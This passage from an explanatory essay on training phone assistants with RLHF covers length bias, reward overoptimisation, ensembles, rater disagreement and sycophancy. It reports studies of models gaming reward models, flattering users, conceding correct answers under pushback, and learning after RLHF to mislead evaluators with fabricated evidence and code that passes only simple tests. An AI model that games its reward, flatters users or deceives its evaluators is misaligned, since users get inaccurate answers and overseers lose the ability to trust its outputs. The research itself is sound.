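Extra length is a bigger problem on a phone than on a server. At 20 tokens a second, WebGPT's increase from 100 to 230 tokens would lengthen the wait from 5 seconds to 11.5. Each extra token also uses battery power, and the user has to scroll through the result on a small screen. Notification summaries have to be short to be useful.

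### Correcting for length

A developer can correct for length in the evaluation, the reward or both. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected the evaluation. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model's quality, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set that difference to zero and recalculated the win rate.

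For example, suppose quality and difficulty together contribute 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, and extra length contributes 0.6. The ordinary win rate is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

With the original scoring, Dubois and colleagues could move one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking for detailed answers instead of concise ones. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the rankings were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that some had gained from the judge's bias.

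Apple's 2024 report used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. Length control estimates which answer would win if both were equally long, so brevity doesn't raise the score. But a phone assistant that gives the same information in half the words should arguably score higher.

Apple's verbosity labels come closer to what a phone user needs, because raters judge whether each answer's length suits the request. A long answer can be right for a recipe but too verbose for a summary. However, the labels affect the reward only indirectly, so a verbose answer doesn't necessarily score lower. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* also doesn't report how the labels affected the length of answers.

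Subtracting a penalty for each token is more direct, but it can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

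Lamparth and colleagues explain that biases are correlated, so blocking one can push training towards another. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting these biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone rather than replaced. They recommend testing a correction on the answers a model gives after optimisation, and measuring confidence, sycophancy and correctness as well as length.

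Some corrections look better than a flat penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, for example, rescales rewards within each group of answers. After training with this method, the Qwen3 model's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. That score alone wouldn't show whether the model had become more overconfident.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

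The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no higher. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty helped more in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. With the length-only reward on RLCD, the model trained with the penalty won 64% of comparisons, while the one trained without it won 51% despite writing much longer answers. They suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely produce. But tripling the penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, and the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO.

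In BOND, which trains a model to match its own best-of-$N$ answers, the choice of $N$ replaces the penalty. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an $N$ eventually leads to overoptimisation, but conjecture that BOND's rank-based reward makes it more robust than standard RLHF.

### Fresh comparisons

A penalty limits how far the assistant can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and new comparisons can correct those mistakes. If the assistant has started writing 80-word summaries, raters can compare them with shorter ones, and the next reward model learns where extra length stops helping.

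Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and a peak gain of 1.8, a second round would add 1.2, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add together.

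In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements faded after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the instruction-tuned model was safer than continuing from the last policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

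Apple says that one of the most important lessons from its 2024 work on RLHF was to collect new comparisons of answers from its best current models, but it gives no figures for the benefit. Unlike the other remedies, this one also requires more work from raters in each round.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models score a good summary 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a padded one 2.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The padded summary has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because the first model mistakenly scores it too high. If the developer uses the lowest score instead of the average, the good summary ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.5.

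*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-$N$ sampling, judging each answer by the lowest score from any model in the ensemble prevented overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not prevent it with that many wrong labels. With PPO, using the lowest score reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

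An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If all three models overrate padding, the padded summary wins however the developer combines the scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models which agreed on ordinary test answers often disagreed on an optimised policy's answers. An ensemble helps where its members disagree, but the errors they shared remained. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when scores are averaged, adding members cancels out independent errors, and the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. Since reward models often learn from the same comparisons, a shared bias towards length is likely.

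Running several reward models also takes more memory. Three models with 3 billion parameters each need 18 GB in total at 16 bits per weight. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces the memory needed by giving one network three scoring heads. Its multi-head model also overoptimised less than a single reward model.

A weight-averaged reward model (WARM) takes up no more memory than a single reward model. The developer trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages each weight across them. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in another, it becomes 0.32 in the merged model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) found that models fine-tuned from a shared starting point stay close enough for this to work, whereas averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Google trained Gemma 3 with weight-averaged reward models but hasn't published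 a comparison with ordinary ones. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), ensembles and weight averaging both make reward models more robust to unfamiliar answers, but neither removes every blind spot.

### Rules can be exploited too

A program that checks an answer against a rule has no learned bias to exploit, but the rule may leave out most of what users want. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward is an extreme case. For WebGPT, the formula was

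$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{156} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly 156 tokens gets the full reward of 1, even if it is just the word "meeting" repeated 156 times. But the KL penalty discourages such an answer.

Pyatkin and colleagues' training on checkable conditions showed that more useful rules have the same weakness. A correct final answer to a sum is harder to fake, because it is most of what the user asked for. For a summary, a rule can enforce a word limit, but the developer still needs a reward model or a person to judge whether the summary is good.

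## What human raters get wrong and where they disagree

A reward model learns what a good summary is from people, who often disagree. When Apple checked random samples of the preference data for its 2025 models, it found that graders had differed on about 20% to 30% of the data, according to the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites three papers from OpenAI and Anthropic in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time.

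### How disagreement limits a reward model

Suppose that every comparison has a right label, and that each grader independently gets it wrong with the same probability $e$. Two graders disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$d = 2e(1-e)$$

Solving for the chance that a grader is right gives

$$1-e = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If graders disagree on 20% of comparisons, each is right 89% of the time. If they disagree on 30%, each is right 82% of the time. Even a reward model that was always right would therefore match a single grader only 82% to 89% of the time.

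This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every comparison, but Apple found that graders disagreed mostly about subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. At the opposite extreme, graders would always agree on the easy comparisons and choose at random on the rest. Two random choices differ half the time, so graders would have to choose at random on 40% to 60% of the comparisons, and the best possible match would be only 70% to 80%. The real limit lies between these extremes. Both calculations also treat Apple's figure as disagreement between two graders. If Apple counted any split among three, the limits would be higher.

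Disagreement among graders doesn't necessarily limit how good the assistant can become. If graders pick the better summary 82% of the time and their mistakes are random, a reward model trained on enough similar pairs still learns which kind of summary is better.

### Choosing prompts that graders agree on

Apple dealt with this disagreement by training its second reward model to find prompts with consistent labels, a quality it calls cohesion. The method uses the fact that when graders disagreed about which answer was better, they usually also had trouble judging how helpful the answers were.

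The selected prompts made graders slightly more satisfied and raised scores by 4% on Arena-Hard and by 10% on Agent Sandbox, a benchmark for agents. Apple compared them with its previous set of text prompts, so some of the gain may have come from other differences between the two sets.

The main objection to this method is that it can drop prompts on which thoughtful people want different things. Suppose a user asks for a reply to a sister who wants to borrow money again. Some graders prefer a firm reply and others a warm one, so the prompt gets a low cohesion score, just as it would if the graders had been careless. The finished assistant will still receive such requests and will answer them with habits learned from less contested ones. Because Apple selects among similar prompts, whole subjects shouldn't disappear, but the most delicate requests within a subject might. Apple doesn't report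 how satisfaction changed on contested prompts.

### What one score does to a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short summary of an email and 40% prefer a longer one that includes the reasons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If both summaries start out equally likely, the best policy for a given KL penalty gives the short one these probabilities:

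| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of the short summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.9997 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, two users in five almost never get the summary they would prefer.

If the assistant knows nothing about a user, the majority's choice is its best guess at what that user prefers. Always writing the short summary would match the user's preference 60% of the time, while choosing at random to reproduce the 60–40 split would match it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. An assistant that knew each user's taste could give everyone the summary they prefer.

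Counting which answers raters choose also ignores how strongly they prefer them. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always gives action A a value of 1. Action B gets a value of 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks its benefit and gives it 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average value is 4. Apple's graders state how strongly they prefer an answer, which recovers some of this information.

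Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and from that point of view RLHF is a voting rule. Casper and colleagues object that it treats disagreement as noise, so the majority wins and under-represented groups may lose out. That majority is also made up of raters, who may differ from the users. About half of OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Casper and colleagues don't expect any rule to satisfy everyone. They compare RLHF with democracies, which also don't satisfy everyone but tend to be more acceptable than less democratic systems, and they want researchers to ask whether RLHF's way of combining preferences is acceptable too.

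One way to handle disagreement among raters is to predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. A reward model that predicts each rater's choice can distinguish a 60–40 split from near-unanimity. The developer still has to decide what to do about a split, and could have the assistant offer both versions or ask the user. This approach requires a record of who made each choice, because developers can't identify hidden groups of raters from anonymous comparisons.

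Another reply is personalisation, which suits a phone because the user's corrections are already on it. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from one user on that user's own machine. It treats corrections, repeated preferences and follow-up questions as feedback, and trains small adapters between requests. With models of about 7 billion parameters, its memory use peaked at 21.6 to 23.5 GB on a 24 GB graphics card, far more than a phone can spare. A 3-billion-parameter model would need less. The main results cover waiting times and memory, so they don't show whether users prefer the adapted answers.

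Personalisation works for matters of taste, such as the length of a summary, but it doesn't settle conflicts in which one person's preferred answer affects someone else. Casper and colleagues argue that no technical method can align a system with several groups that hold conflicting views.

### Agreeing with the user

Errors that raters share do not cancel out over many comparisons the way random errors do. For example, raters may prefer answers that agree with the user. Training on these preferences would produce sycophancy, where an assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

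In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five large assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

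Researchers studied what raters reward, using 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these features. The formula predicted the choice correctly in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

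A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by using another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

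Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the assistant became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to the user. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only source.

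The 23 features did not separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated them in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority verdict of human judges 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

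| Users' claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was much weaker when agreement was wrong, but in Chatbot Arena it was stronger. One possible reason is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's crowd workers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment sampled annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and they slightly preferred answers that challenged invalid moral claims.

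These results weaken the claim that raters in general like flattery. Human feedback could still contribute to sycophancy, because a reward model might learn to favor agreement from many valid claims and then favor agreement with invalid ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined only the labels and did not train models on them. Sycophancy can also rise without human labels, as it did in Olmo 3 after training on pairs that contrasted a large model's answers with a small one's. The Meta team cites experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

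Personalisation can make the problem worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Putting 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions between the profile and the user's question reduced the rise to 2.4 points, but a small assistant with a context window of about 4,000 tokens cannot fit that many. None of the 14 models runs on a phone, and the users were synthetic, so the size of the effect on a phone is unknown.

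### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters can also approve an answer because it is well argued. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training with PPO makes this more common. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, roughly twice the size of those on phones. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

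For the reading task, the researchers trained separate versions against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

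Human evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
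| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Evaluators' approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests evaluators thought of.

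Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the models were trained, so the result was not due to a few easily fooled people. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

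Three minutes is little time to check an argument against 5,000 tokens of text. A rater can fully check a one-sentence summary of a short email in that time, so the effect should be weaker for much of what a phone assistant does. It could be stronger for summaries of long documents, which raters are tempted to skim.

### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

A confident tone can hide errors even when the answer makes no argument. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the style in which models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

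| Style | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Unfaithful to the request: crowd | Unfaithful to the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowd raters found the fewest errors in assertive answers, although the researchers counted the most errors in them. The label "unfaithful to the request" covers summaries that change what the article reported, which is the fault that matters most when a phone summarises a message.

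The researchers checked about 300 answers in five styles, or roughly 60 per style, so small differences between styles could be chance. They also weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But in the assertive style, the rate of factual errors they found differed from the crowd's by about 22 percentage points, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

Crowd workers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Good answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores. Llama 2 13B, the only model in the comparison trained with online RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways. The smallest model had 6 billion parameters, so the study didn't test phone-sized models.

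### When users' thumbs became a reward

An update to GPT-4o, a large model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

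Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. The main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 20% and the main reward 80%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. If the scores stay the same but the thumbs reward's weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

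*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers found OpenAI's model slightly "off", but that the company launched it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials measured the same kind of user approval that the training had rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive friendliness, and that ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect. The role of memory fits the later finding about user profiles. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

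Apple's policy of not training on users' interactions prevents sycophancy from arising this way. The company also promises to improve its AI tools "with the help of user feedback", but doesn't explain how. A thumbs-down from a user often marks a failure that a paid grader would never see, so the policy also excludes useful training data. Paid graders can also favor sycophantic answers. In Sharma and colleagues' test, crowd workers sometimes preferred answers that endorsed misconceptions they did not hold themselves.

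### The argument that some limits are fundamental

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. A problem is fundamental if solving it fully would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They consider careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters and raters' harmful biases tractable, because developers can select, train and pay raters better. They consider it fundamental that answers can mislead raters. Their argument for this has four premises:

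1. A reward model learns what raters approve of, which is not always what benefits the user.
2. Some bad answers look good to raters, even to raters with all the relevant information and plenty of time.
3. Optimisation favours whatever earns approval, including answers that only look good.
4. Better raters make fewer mistakes, but human ability is limited, so some mistakes will always remain.

They conclude that developers should either avoid RLHF where raters can be misled or add safeguards of another kind.

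The gap between approval and benefit follows from how the method works, so the first premise is hard to dispute. The claim that bad answers can look good applies to summaries as well as to very advanced systems. In a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022), which Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. There is less to miss in a short email, so the claim is weaker for notifications than for long documents.

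An experiment by Wen and colleagues a year later supports the premise about optimisation. The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. Picking the best of several answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, because a reward model that sometimes rewards flattery also rewards truth. Optimisation can therefore exploit a flaw in the reward, but the flaw doesn't always determine the result.

Human ability is limited, but we can't infer from this how many mistakes will remain. A developer of a phone assistant could accept the whole argument and still find the remaining mistakes rare enough to ship the assistant. The argument's conclusion also depends on what counts as RLHF. If a rater uses an AI critic to find errors and then picks the better answer, some would call this improved RLHF and others a different method.

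Casper and colleagues also describe the inability of one reward function to represent a diverse society as a fundamental problem. They concede in an appendix that this is a limit of AI alignment in general. A developer who gave up RLHF would still have to decide whose preferences to follow.

### Replacing or helping the rater

A language model can supply the labels instead of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as successful for fine-tuning language models. It can work for a small model with a narrow task. In *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a mobile rewriting model on examples from a larger model and then with rewards from simple rules, without collecting any human training data. They report that it beat the leading large models of the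 time at rewriting. They still used human labels for one of the benchmarks they tested it on.

Using a model as the judge removes careless mistakes, but its labels may not match people's. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Apple's graders disagreed with each other 20% to 30% of the time, so a model's label may be about as good as another person's on some tasks and much worse on others. A model judge also repeats its mistakes on every similar pair, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Casper and colleagues also point out that someone has to make sure an AI judge is aligned before a developer can rely on it to align an assistant.

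Developers can give the judge written principles, which anyone can read and correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such principles affect sycophancy in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the only phone-sized model in this group of studies. They chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a Claude model write grading instructions for each. Nobody asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained one copy of Llama with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that favoured its opposite.

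After 1,000 training steps with GRPO, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites. The copy trained to emphasise the value had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. The average gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, and the gap for supportiveness reached 6.0 points. The team picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement in some pairs and less in others.

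The three-point gap is small compared with the overall rate, since a copy trained by a judge with neutral instructions still agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of tests. The 14 larger models ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% on similar questions asked without a user profile. So the wording of the principles made some difference, but most of the small model's sycophancy had another source.

Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers picked with the request were consistently less sycophantic than those picked without it, but more sycophantic than those picked by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The researchers ran this test only with large models.

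Developers can also keep human raters and give them help. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators could already run each program on their own test cases, but their error rate still rose from 31% to 46% because the trained model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests. Such help works only if it finds errors that the training hasn't taught the model to hide. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance for raters, such as critiques and debates between models, has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

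A checklist can help raters take errors into account. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some raters checked each answer for ten kinds of error before giving it an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores reflected the errors more closely than the scores of raters without the list. Apple's graders mark truthfulness, instruction following and other qualities separately, which may help in the same way. But such marks are not independent. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different request, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse.
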